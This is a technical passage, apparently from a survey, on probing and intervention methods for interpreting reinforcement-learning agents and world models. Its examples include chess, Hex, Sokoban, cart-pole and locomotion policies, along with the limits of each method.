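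The same experiment suggests that information can also fade when a competing preference overrides it. In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network chose a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of these puzzles.

A study of the board game Hex suggests an explanation that fits Lomasov and colleagues' results particularly well. Lovering and colleagues probed an agent on a 9x9 board for patterns such as the "bridge", two pieces that a player can join in either of two ways, so that the opponent cannot block both. They made a short-term version of each pattern, where completing it wins the game at once, and a long-term version, where completing it helps but isn't enough to win. Probes detected the short-term versions most accurately in the final layers and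 the long-term versions most accurately in the middle layers.

Control of the centre and knight outposts are long-term concepts. If a network's final layers mainly keep information relevant to the next move, scores for such concepts should fall in those layers, and explaining the drop doesn't require an alien way of thinking. AlphaZero also fits this pattern, since mate threats became easier to decode in deeper layers while imbalance became harder. Lovering and colleagues note the similarity between the two games. They suggest that short-term concepts either need more layers to compute, because they involve the whole board, or stay close to the output because they determine the move.

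Deep layers may still contain unfamiliar concepts. When McGrath and colleagues decomposed AlphaZero's activations without using human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in later layers, some of which may have no human name. A low score for a human concept is not evidence of such patterns, because it shows only that one probe failed to find that concept.

### When a concept and the agent's play do not match

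The Hex agent, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search that explores possible continuations. Lovering and colleagues asked which of the two acquires a concept first. For each useful pattern, they built 100 test boards on which the agent would win if it answered the opponent's moves correctly and lose otherwise. They ran these tests and their probes at 21 checkpoints.

The agent's play began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe scores did. Moves chosen with search improved before moves chosen by the network alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds the right replies by calculation, and that the network then learns the concept because it is trained to imitate the search results.

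This order is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. Lovering and colleagues counted an improvement from the first checkpoint at which a measure rose 5% above its starting level. A pass rate and a probe score may not be equally sensitive, so a concept could start to form in the network before the probe's score reaches that threshold. They also say that they did not test whether errors in representing a concept cause errors in play. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who probes a controller that includes a planner, because the planner may be supplying a concept that the network lacks.

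The agent also failed to learn to avoid "dead cells", as every good Hex player does. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. Probes detected dead cells less well than most of the useful patterns, and at the end of training the agent still played in them in 25% of tests. Training did little to discourage this, because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided. Similarly, a plant controller might not learn to track valve wear if the reward doesn't include it, even if operators consider it essential.

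Conversely, a network can represent the right concepts and still play badly. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what a human player of a given rating would do. They selected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. The share of best moves rose from 14% in the lowest rating band they report to 89% in the highest, but probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every setting.

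Jiao and colleagues then trained new output layers, one for each of 71 concepts, and left the rest of the network unchanged. From the same low-rating activations, these layers found the best move 83% of the time. Maia-2 therefore did not blunder because it lacked information. An engineer who saw only the probe scores could not have told that the network was choosing bad moves.

The results from chess and Hex suggest how engineers could interpret the same patterns in a controller:

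| Result | What it can mean | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement:** the probe finds a concept that experts consider important | Training taught the network to compute it; the concept was already easy to read from the input; the probe is reading a confounder, as piece counts might stand in for mate threats; the network represents it but the policy makes little use of it, as in Maia-2 | Raw-input and untrained baselines; test data in which the confounder does not vary; an intervention |
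| **Absence:** the probe does not find the concept in any layer | The agent lacks it; the reward gives no reason to learn it, as with dead cells; the probe or its penalty is unsuitable; a planner supplies it | A nonlinear probe or a weaker penalty; a review of the reward; situations in which the right action depends on the concept |
| **Late loss:** the score peaks and then falls in deeper layers | Later layers use the information and discard it; they encode it nonlinearly or in activations that the probe does not read; the concept does not bear on the next action; another preference overrides it | A nonlinear probe on all of the layer's activations; a comparison of short-term and long-term versions of the concept; the action that each layer would choose |
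| **Structured error:** the probe's largest errors have something in common | The experts' formula leaves out something that the network takes into account, as with the capturable queens; the network lacks part of the concept; the labels are wrong in those situations | Expert review of the situations; new data chosen to test the suspected pattern |

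## Testing whether the agent uses a concept it represents

Maia-2 blundered even though probes could recover nearly every chess concept from its activations. A plant controller's activations may likewise encode feed composition without that information affecting its commands. Tests of whether an agent uses a concept range from running a regression on recorded data to training a second agent, and the tests that take less work rule out fewer other explanations.

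### Why a decodable concept may play no part

One reason a network can represent a concept it does not use is leftover information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them, while others saw an ordinary sample of the same size. In one design, probes then read the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the first group and 82.9% from the second. Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the embeddings were random at the start, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still almost the same for both groups.

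A camera-based controller built on a ready-made image network could retain information from that network's earlier training that it doesn't use. Unused information can also pass through a network that had no earlier training. Ravichander and colleagues made a task where only the first letters of two strings mattered, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the c from the trained network's activations, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes detected the c less accurately in them, so a decodable concept may be slightly better evidence of use in a small policy network than in a large one.

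The other main reason is that the probe may be reading a confounder, which can happen even when it could read the concept itself perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a common kind of linear probe, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Suppose one activation is +1 when the concept is true and −1 when it is false, and a second activation, which represents a confounder, has the same values in the examples nearest the boundary. The gap is 2 if the probe uses only the first activation and about 2.8 if it uses both, so the fitting procedure gives weight to both.

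In control, the agent's own policy can create the confounder. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes an agent that must fetch a key before going to a door. On the best route, the agent always has the key by the time it reaches a certain square, so a probe for the key fitted on the agent's own runs might only be detecting the agent's location. Engineers could check by starting some episodes on that square without the key.

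### Regressing the value estimate on concepts

The cheapest test asks whether the concepts predict the agent's output. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's value estimate, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For each checkpoint, they fitted

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is a list of concept values, w the list of their weights, b a constant, and tanh a function that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. They used 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing.

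When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights took about 128,000 training steps to settle near the values that chess books give. The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, when many of these concepts also became decodable. Space, which roughly measures how much of the board a side controls, came late and had a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

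The regression still shows only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues say of their approach in general. It compares AlphaZero's output with scores that Stockfish computes from the board and doesn't use the activations, so any network with similar evaluations would give similar weights, however it arrived at them. The effects of concepts that vary together are also hard to separate. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility, so some of the weight on one may belong to the other.

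A regression over ordinary states can also understate the importance of a concept that rarely matters but is decisive when it does. *Prism* (2026) studied a board-game agent that assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts before it chooses a move. The researchers replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. The win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, and by 48.2 points for another that was active in only 15.4%. These drops reflect how much is at stake in those positions rather than what the concept contributes, but they do show that frequency is a poor guide to importance.

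For a controller, engineers should regress the action as well as the value estimate. Many training methods use a separate network for the value estimate and leave it out of the finished controller, so a concept could predict that network's output well without influencing the force applied to the cart.

### Erasing the concept from the activations

A more direct test is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fit a linear probe and remove the direction it reads. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, the new activations are

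h′ = h − (w·h)w

They then fit another probe to what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat this until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, with the words themselves visible in the input. BERT's accuracy was about 94%. Probes could read a word's part of speech 92% of the time, and erasing this information from the last layer reduced BERT's accuracy to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from removing those particular directions. Probes could also tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may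 already have used it, so the result applies only to the part of the network after the erasure.

#### How erased information comes back

This method removes only what a linear probe can read. An erased concept can survive in a form that linear probes read poorly, as facts about the queen did in the chess autoencoder. For example, a layer might carry the pendulum's ω, cosθ and energy, where energy is ½ω² + 10cosθ. Erasing energy also removes cosθ, which varies with energy, but leaves ω, which has no linear relation to energy. If the next layer's ReLU units compute |ω|, a linear probe can again read about 60% of the energy's variance.

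Elazar and colleagues observed this kind of recovery in BERT. When they erased part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they erased it from a layer after the seventh, later probes lost 17 to 46 points. If a controller behaves normally after an erasure, engineers should probe the later layers before concluding that it doesn't use the concept. If the controller receives new sensor readings at every step, they also have to repeat the erasure at every step.

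#### Damage to agents that never used the concept

Performance can also drop when the agent doesn't use the concept. If the probe gives weight to a confounder, erasure also removes part of the confounder, which the agent may depend on. Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that could not have learned to use a concept because its value never changed in their training data, so erasing it should have made no difference. In an artificial task, repeated erasure eventually reduced every classifier to guessing. In a task with real sentences, this happened whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for the erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated.

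Engineers can reduce this risk by fitting the probes on constructed states in which the concept varies independently of other features. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing any removal method on a network known not to use the concept. For friction, that could be a walking controller trained on only one floor surface. If erasing friction makes the robot fall, the erasure has also removed something else the controller needs.

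Elazar and colleagues checked their erasures by giving the correct labels back to the network and retraining its final stage. For most properties, accuracy recovered, which suggests that losing this information had caused the drop.

Erasure tests whether a direction is necessary, but researchers can also test whether a set of directions is sufficient by keeping those directions and scrambling the rest. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) applied this test to an agent with memory. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour, but only about 50 if it started with a memory state copied from a successful run. It still needed about 50 when the researchers kept only the directions picked out by a correlation analysis and randomised all the others, which shows that those directions are sufficient for the faster start.

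### Changing the concept and watching behaviour

Erasing a concept shows at most that it matters to the agent's behaviour. Changing the concept to a different value also lets engineers check whether behaviour changes in the way that value implies. The Sokoban study *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* is the clearest example of this in a reinforcement learning agent.

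Its probes read the agent's planned steps and box pushes from the activations for each square. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer (a direction or "never"), one weight per activation at that square. To make the agent represent a different plan, the researchers added the weights for the answer they wanted to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w

The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. In one set of levels, the routes were paths for the agent itself. The researchers added the weights for "never" to every square on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In the other set, they did the same for two routes along which the agent could push a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An intervention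 counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The strict definition of success makes these results persuasive. An agent merely confused by the edit would be more likely to get stuck than to finish the puzzle by a longer route. Random weights of similar size sometimes worked, probably because almost any disturbance on the short path can make it less attractive. Their success also varied widely from one set to another, so a single random edit would have been a poor baseline.

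The researchers also used edits to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels in which the agent's first push tends to block a corridor that it needs later. Without help or extra time to compute, the agent solved none of them. Edits that steered it into the corridor, or toward pushing the box aside, allowed it to solve levels of this kind. In layer 2, edits to the agent's path worked well but edits to the box's route did no better than random ones. The box edits worked much better in layer 3. Anyone who had tried only box edits in layer 2 might have concluded that the agent doesn't use its plans for the boxes.

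Work on recurrent Sokoban networks supports the same conclusion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found a plan that influences behaviour and predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified 59 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, that appeared to hold planned paths. Disabling these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%.

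#### States the network never visits

Editing activations can create a combination that no real situation produces. Suppose two activations in a pendulum controller encode cosθ and sinθ. When the pendulum is horizontal, they are 0 and 1. If an engineer changes only the first to 1, to represent an upright pendulum, the pair becomes 1 and 1, which is not the cosine and sine of any angle, and nothing in training determined how the controller should respond to it.

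*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses similar geometry to show that swapping single activations between real states will eventually produce unreal ones in almost any network. The paper also measures how far three popular intervention methods shift activations away from real states. Some shifts are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In constructed examples, this produced the behaviour that the researchers' hypothesis predicted, but through a pathway the network would not normally use. It could also change behaviour in ways that the test did not reveal.

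Chess shows why the problem is hard to avoid. McGrath and colleagues describe a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. Any change to the position that affects whether the opponent can capture that queen also changes other facts about the position. An edit to the activations can change that fact alone, which may make later computations incoherent.

Keeping edits small helps, as long as they are strong enough to have an effect. In the Sokoban study, weak edits had little effect. Very strong ones were less successful, which the researchers attribute to activations being pushed outside their normal range. For the pendulum, engineers could copy both activations from a real upright state instead of changing one. They should also compare the edited activations with those recorded in normal operation.

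*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also recommends comparing an edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. On the cart-pole, for example, an edit to the pole's velocity should affect the push differently from an equally large edit to the cart's position.

Sometimes a test should lead to no conclusion about whether an agent uses a concept. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an attempt to steer a language model failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance, so they reported the experiment as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the model didn't use the information.

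### Retraining without the concept

The test that takes the most computation is to train a second agent that never encounters the concept and measure how much worse it performs. This test doesn't change any activations, so it avoids the problem of unreal states. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with the neural network that evaluates positions in Stockfish 15.1, a much later version than the one McGrath and colleagues used.

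For each of six concepts, they trained an agent without the positions in which the concept was true. This removed less than 14% of the training data for each concept. Each agent then played 9,000 games against the regular version. The loss in playing strength is given in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. An agent that loses 31.6 points scores about 45.5% against the regular version instead of 50%.

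| Concept hidden in training | Score against the regular agent | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
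| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson designed the pawn concept to be irrelevant, and its effect is indistinguishable from zero. The other results mostly agree with chess books, which value a pair of bishops much more than a pair of knights. To check that they had not simply damaged the agents, they estimated how much each agent valued its pieces. The agent that had never seen a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the one that had never seen a queen advantage valued the queen at about half a pawn less than the regular agent did.

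They then tested whether probe scores could have predicted these losses. Probes on the regular network were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although training without the bishop pair concept lowered Elo twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in Elo was 0.69. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.92, was the drop in a small neural network probe's accuracy when they moved it from the regular agent to the one trained without the concept.

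Six concepts are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is about −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and about 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The better predictor also has limited practical value because it requires the retrained agent, and anyone who has that agent can measure its performance directly.

Discarding positions may also remove other useful knowledge that tends to occur with the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson tried to avoid this when they chose their concepts, but acknowledge that it could have affected the results. The retrained agent is also a different network from the original. Its losses show that experience of the concept is useful for playing chess, which is strong evidence that the original agent learned something from it, but they don't show where or how the original network uses it.

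Engineers can seldom hide a concept from a controller by discarding examples, because quantities such as velocity and friction always have some value. They can instead hold the quantity constant during training. A walking robot trained at only one level of friction gains nothing during training from distinguishing floors by their friction. If it walks as well on varied floors as a robot trained at many levels, the second robot probably gains little from representing friction.

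### What is feasible on a physical controller

The regression needs only logs and a copy of the network. Engineers can also erase or edit activations without sending the changed commands to the motors, by replaying recorded sensor data through the copy and comparing its commands with the original ones. This can test whether encoding a faster fall makes the controller push harder, because the push should change at once. But replay can't show how a building controller's estimate of the heat in the walls affects comfort over hours, because the recorded temperatures don't respond to the new commands.

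To see those longer effects, engineers need a simulator, or a test rig with a conventional controller ready to take over. Researchers have also intervened on driving models, and the same applies there because nobody should test a first edit on a public road. Sometimes engineers can change the real quantity instead of the activations, for example by attaching a weight to the pole. The resulting states are physically possible, but the sensor readings change along with the concept, and the controller may be responding directly to those readings.

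Retraining is realistic mainly for controllers that learned in simulation. On a real plant, engineers would have to run a controller they expect to be worse for long enough to measure a small difference. With 100 games instead of 9,000, the uncertainty in Pálsson and Björnsson's scores would have been about five percentage points, enough to hide even the effect of the queen.

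## Simulated control tasks with known physics

Simple simulated machines such as the pendulum and the cart-pole are closer to an engineer's problems than chess is, and researchers can still check each probe's output exactly because the simulator records the true position and velocity of every part. They also know the physics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in the standard cart-pole, the next state follows from the present state, the force on the cart, and constants such as the two masses, the pole's length and gravity. Researchers can therefore check what a network predicts will happen next as well as what it represents about the present.

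Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran both checks on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). An arm at rest stays put until a motor moves it, whereas a pendulum or pole keeps moving under gravity. The tasks are deliberately simple, so good results would not show that the methods can handle a harder system. But a network that can't predict a single pole is unlikely to predict a walking robot.

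### Three world models and two conditions

The study compared DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Each has an encoder, which turns observations into a list of activations called the *latent state*, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict reward and value, but not to reconstruct observations. LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns to predict the next latent state without reward, and users add a planner after training.

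Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model on the true physical state and, separately, on camera images. They used four random starts for every combination of model, input and task, for 72 networks in total. For testing, they recorded 1,000 episodes per task, each 100 steps long, with random actions that covered a wide range of states. Tests on episodes from each model's own controller led to the same conclusions.

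They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations:

1. The latent state determines the true state. If two latent states are identical, the true states behind them are identical too.
2. Predicted and actual latent states agree. If zₜ is the latent state, aₜ the action and f̂ the dynamics model, then f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁, where zₜ₊₁ is the latent state that the encoder produces after the next real observation.

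They tested the first condition with a separate nonlinear probe for each physical variable, fitted on 80% of the episodes and scored on the rest. A nonlinear probe is suitable here because the condition requires only that the information be present. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels, so 100% corresponds to guessing.

That control doesn't show what training contributed, least of all in the networks that receive the velocities as inputs.

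For the second condition, they defined *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). They start the dynamics model from the first latent state of an episode and let it predict H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without seeing any further observations. Then they compare its prediction, ẑ_H, with the latent state that the encoder computes from the real observations:

LRC(H) = r²(z_H, ẑ_H)

They reported the score as a percentage. Because each model has its own latent space, they also used the probes to convert the predictions into positions and velocities and compared those with the simulator's. The two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.81 across models and tasks.

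An encoder can have high consistency without capturing the information needed for control. For example, if it kept only the position of a shadow drifting steadily across the background, its output would be easy to predict but useless for balancing a pole. In a milder case from *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), one version of the cart-pole model had a consistency of 89% one second ahead, but nonlinear probes explained only 39% of the variance in the true state.

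### What the probes recovered

Averaged across tasks, errors for positions and angles were 0 to 7% of the error from guessing in most conditions, whether the models had learned from true states or from images. Errors for velocities ranged from 3 to 22%, and image-trained models did much worse than state-trained ones because they have to work out velocity by comparing images. Errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast, which is also when a small mistake soon puts a prediction far off.

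On the cart-pole, the scores were:

| World model | Trained on | Velocity error (guessing = 100%) | LRC after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True states | 2.3% | 95% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 9.5% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | True states | 1.2% | 97% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 11.5% | 30% |
| LeWM | True states | 0.7% | 100% |
| LeWM | Images | 10.2% | 97% |

The three image-trained models had similar velocity errors but very different consistency, so they would have seemed about equal from the probe results alone. Consistency over ten steps did not predict success either, since the image-trained LeWM earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 for the version trained on true states.

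To find out how much the missing velocities mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new models that received the true velocities along with the images. TD-MPC2's velocity error fell to 1.9% and its consistency after ten steps rose to 81%. But when it received only one image with the velocities, its consistency fell from 80% after ten steps to 5% after thirty. Adding the velocities raised LeWM's reward only to 178, and DreamerV3's consistency got worse. Poor velocity estimates therefore explain only some of the inaccurate predictions.

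In the same experiment, the probes' velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than guessing, when TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one image and no velocities. The probes' success with three images must therefore have come from what the networks extracted by comparing the images, not from inferring velocity from position.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the images with a scrambled version of the true state. The scrambling was reversible, so it removed no information, not even velocity, but it made the information hard to use. LeWM solved the cart-pole task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

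### Why perfect decoding can hide wrong physics

Suppose a pole leans 5 degrees to the left and is falling at 20 degrees per second. A probe can read both numbers correctly from the latent state zₜ while the dynamics model f̂ wrongly predicts that the pole will rise. The probe's score doesn't reflect this error because the probe uses only zₜ. Replacing the predictions of f̂ with random numbers would leave the score unchanged.

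Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated the consequences for control with an artificial cart-pole planner that contained no learned world model. At each decision it tried 50 random sequences of actions in the true simulator, chose the best one and carried out its first action. The researchers then corrupted one part of the planner at a time:

| What they changed | Probe results | LRC and reward |
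|---|---|---|
| Added random errors to the predictions; the planner still received the true state | Linear and nonlinear probes stayed perfect | Both fell together |
| Added random errors to the predictions; the planner received a scrambled state | Linear probes did poorly even without any errors; nonlinear probes stayed perfect | Both fell together |
| Added noise when unscrambling the state; the predictions followed the true physics | Decoding stayed high | LRC collapsed; reward could stay high |

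In the first case, the planner had the exact positions and velocities of the cart and pole but predicted their next movements incorrectly. In the second, a linear probe revealed a problem, but a different one lowered the reward.

The third case shows that consistency can be too strict a measure. A small error in the starting state grows over thirty steps of prediction, but a planner that reads the state again before every action can correct the error in time.

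These cases separate *static* knowledge, which concerns the present state, from *dynamic* knowledge, which concerns how that state will change. Velocity is static knowledge even though it describes motion. A probe for present quantities can test whether an agent represents that a pole is falling at 20 degrees per second, but not whether it represents how a push to the left would change that speed.

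Engineers can test an agent's dynamics model by running it forward, decoding its predictions and comparing them with what happened. Predicted latent states can drift away from the ones used to fit the probes, so some of the error may come from the probes. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) includes probes for the change in state as well as for the state itself.

A model-free policy has no dynamics model to run forward. In a cart-pole task, engineers could probe its activations for the pole's angle half a second later, but a powerful probe that can read the present angle and velocity might learn the physics by itself. It would be more informative to change the physics, for example by lengthening the pole, and check whether the policy adjusts its pushes as the equations require.

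### High reward with inaccurate predictions

The image-trained versions of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. TD-MPC2 can tolerate this because it normally predicts only three steps ahead. It uses a value estimate for the rewards after that and a learned policy to suggest promising actions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation by removing the reward, value and policy networks and planning with TD-MPC2's latent dynamics alone. The planner decoded each predicted latent state with a probe and preferred actions that brought the pole closer to upright. It needed to look at least 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pole up.

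At those horizons, models trained on true states scored about 900 out of 1,000, as much as the complete agent. Models trained on images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart-pole. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough for both kinds of model. The removed networks had evidently been making up for inaccurate dynamics on the two swing-up tasks, although some of the drop in score may come from errors in how the probe decodes the predictions.

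The researchers then analysed a published version of TD-MPC2 that had learned 30 tasks, with 11 kinds of simulated body, in a single training run. It receives physical states directly instead of extracting them from images. Across the tasks, its reward and its consistency after 30 steps were not significantly correlated (ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). On several tasks, including most of those with a two-legged walker, it earned nearly the maximum reward even though its consistency was close to zero. Consistency was generally lower for bodies with more variables to track.

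With 30 tasks, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.45 to 0.26, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The comparison is also between tasks that differ in how much accurate prediction they require, so it doesn't show whether an agent with better predictions would earn more reward on a single task.

A pendulum experiment in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared two world models on a task in which the damping varied between episodes and the agent couldn't observe it. One model's prediction error was about eight times the other's, but planning worked about equally well with either.

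Other evidence suggests that successful agents do learn dynamics, but not necessarily in the part called a world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered the dynamics of several environments from the value estimates of model-free agents trained to reach many goals. It also found evidence that better agents had more accurate implicit models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider likewise suggest that the policy and value networks may encode predictive information that the explicit dynamics model lacks.

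Where an agent holds this knowledge matters to engineers who want to reuse part of the agent. Suppose a plant controller performs well, probes can decode temperature and flow from it, and engineers want to use its dynamics model to forecast breaches of a new safety limit. If the value network has been compensating for the model's poor predictions, the forecasts could be useless, because the value network learned about the old objective and isn't used in forecasting.

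Good probe results can also accompany poor control. In a simple two-room navigation task, LeWM matched or beat a rival model on every probe but planned worse. *LeWorldModel* attributes the difference in planning to something other than the representation, such as the dynamics model or the planner.

Schmidt and colleagues improved the learned dynamics by training their models to predict 10 to 40 steps ahead instead of one, and by having the dynamics model predict the change in the latent state rather than the next state. Averaged over the three tasks, consistency one second ahead rose from 37–51% to 96–98%. Planning then worked for the pendulum and Reacher, but it failed on the cart-pole from images despite the higher consistency, with a reward of at most 232 out of 1,000.

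### Finding structure first and naming it afterwards

Probing starts from a list of concepts, so it can't find anything the experts left off the list. Some researchers instead look for structure in an agent's behaviour or activations first, then ask whether it resembles something people know. The outcome depends heavily on how they judge the resemblance.

#### Gait phases

When people and animals walk, each leg alternates between a stance phase, when it supports the body, and a swing phase, when it moves forward through the air. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for similar phases in a policy that makes HalfCheetah run. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional simulated robot with one front leg and one back leg. They recorded 5,000 time steps, mapped the robot's states onto a plane so that similar states lay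 close together, and grouped them. They used ten groups because that number made the next group most predictable.

For nine of the ten groups, the robot went to the same next group more than 70% of the time. The tenth led to two groups almost equally often, which produced a short cycle of six phases and a long one of ten. A simpler model fitted to the policy's actions in each phase explained between 61 and 90% of the variance. In the phase where the cycles split, the body's pitching speed had more influence on the actions when the long cycle followed.

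Yasui and colleagues judged the match with human knowledge by eye. They made pictures of randomly chosen states from each group and recognised phases such as flight, landing on the front leg and pulling in the back leg. They had no independent raters and did not define the phases in advance, for example with a threshold for foot contact. A biomechanics expert who labelled the same pictures without knowing their groups would have provided stronger evidence.

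The researchers describe the phases as something the policy has learned internally, but they found them by grouping the robot's states, not the policy's activations. Any controller that produced the same gait, even one written by hand, would give the same phases. To test whether the network represents the phases, researchers would have to probe its activations and compare the scores with those of a probe trained on the raw inputs.

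The method also didn't transfer well at first. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) report that it found no consistent phases for the four-legged robot Ant or the two-legged Walker2D. They revised it to include each step's action and the following state and action, and to discourage groups in which the robot stays for many steps. Their measure of regularity rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D.

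Walker2D's low score doesn't show that its gait is irregular, because a regular gait can also score low. The measure multiplies the chance of leaving a phase at a given step by the chance of moving to its most common successor at that step. If every phase lasted ten steps and always led to the same next phase, both chances would be 0.1 and the score would be 0.01. The pictures were more informative, since they showed the walker dragging one leg like a rod while the other did the work, a gait that a biomechanics expert would immediately question.

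*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) measures how many independent ways the output of a walking policy's network responds to changes in its input. Calculating this separately for each phase of the gait revealed structure that a single value for the whole gait had hidden.

#### Cycles in an agent's memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* analysed activations directly. Its agents either navigated small mazes, seeing only the squares around them, or played simple video games. They repeated the same maze or level several times and kept their memory between attempts. Once an agent had settled on a route, its memory activations traced a closed loop that repeated with every attempt. After a small disturbance the activations usually returned to the loop, whereas similar disturbances grew in untrained networks.

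Repeating a maze repeats the observations, which could force almost any memory into a loop. The researchers therefore started the memory from 100,000 random states and fed it the same recorded observations over and over. Many loops formed, and the researchers kept only those that produced the actions that would have led to those observations.

They then asked whether similar routes had similar loops. They compared the routes with the centres of the loops, using a method that finds matching directions of variation in two datasets. The correlations stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions they examined. In a randomised network that had to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third dimension. The length and direction of a route varied smoothly across the map of loops.

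The maze study gives stronger evidence about internal structure than the gait study, since it uses activations, a randomised baseline and the interventions on memory described earlier. But the comparison is with the agent's own routes, not with what people know about mazes. The researchers used the human concepts of route length and direction only to colour the map. They also say they have not tested continuous control, where nothing resets the task and the memory might settle into a different pattern.

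#### Single neurons and combinations of concepts

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to describe what individual neurons represent in agents that landed a simulated spacecraft or played blackjack. For the lander, they divided each physical variable into intervals, such as "descending at between 0.2 and 0.4", and added concepts for whether each leg was touching the ground. They then searched for the combination of up to five concepts, built with "and", "or" and "not", that best matched each neuron in the second hidden layer.

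They counted a neuron as active when its output was positive and scored the match over 10,000 states:

J = (states where the neuron is active and the concept is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

One neuron in the lander agent matched the concept "the left or right leg is touching the ground". In the blackjack agent, one neuron matched "the player's cards total 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. This neuron pushed the agent towards taking no more cards, which agrees with standard strategy. Another matched "the dealer shows a 7 or higher" with a score of 0.89.

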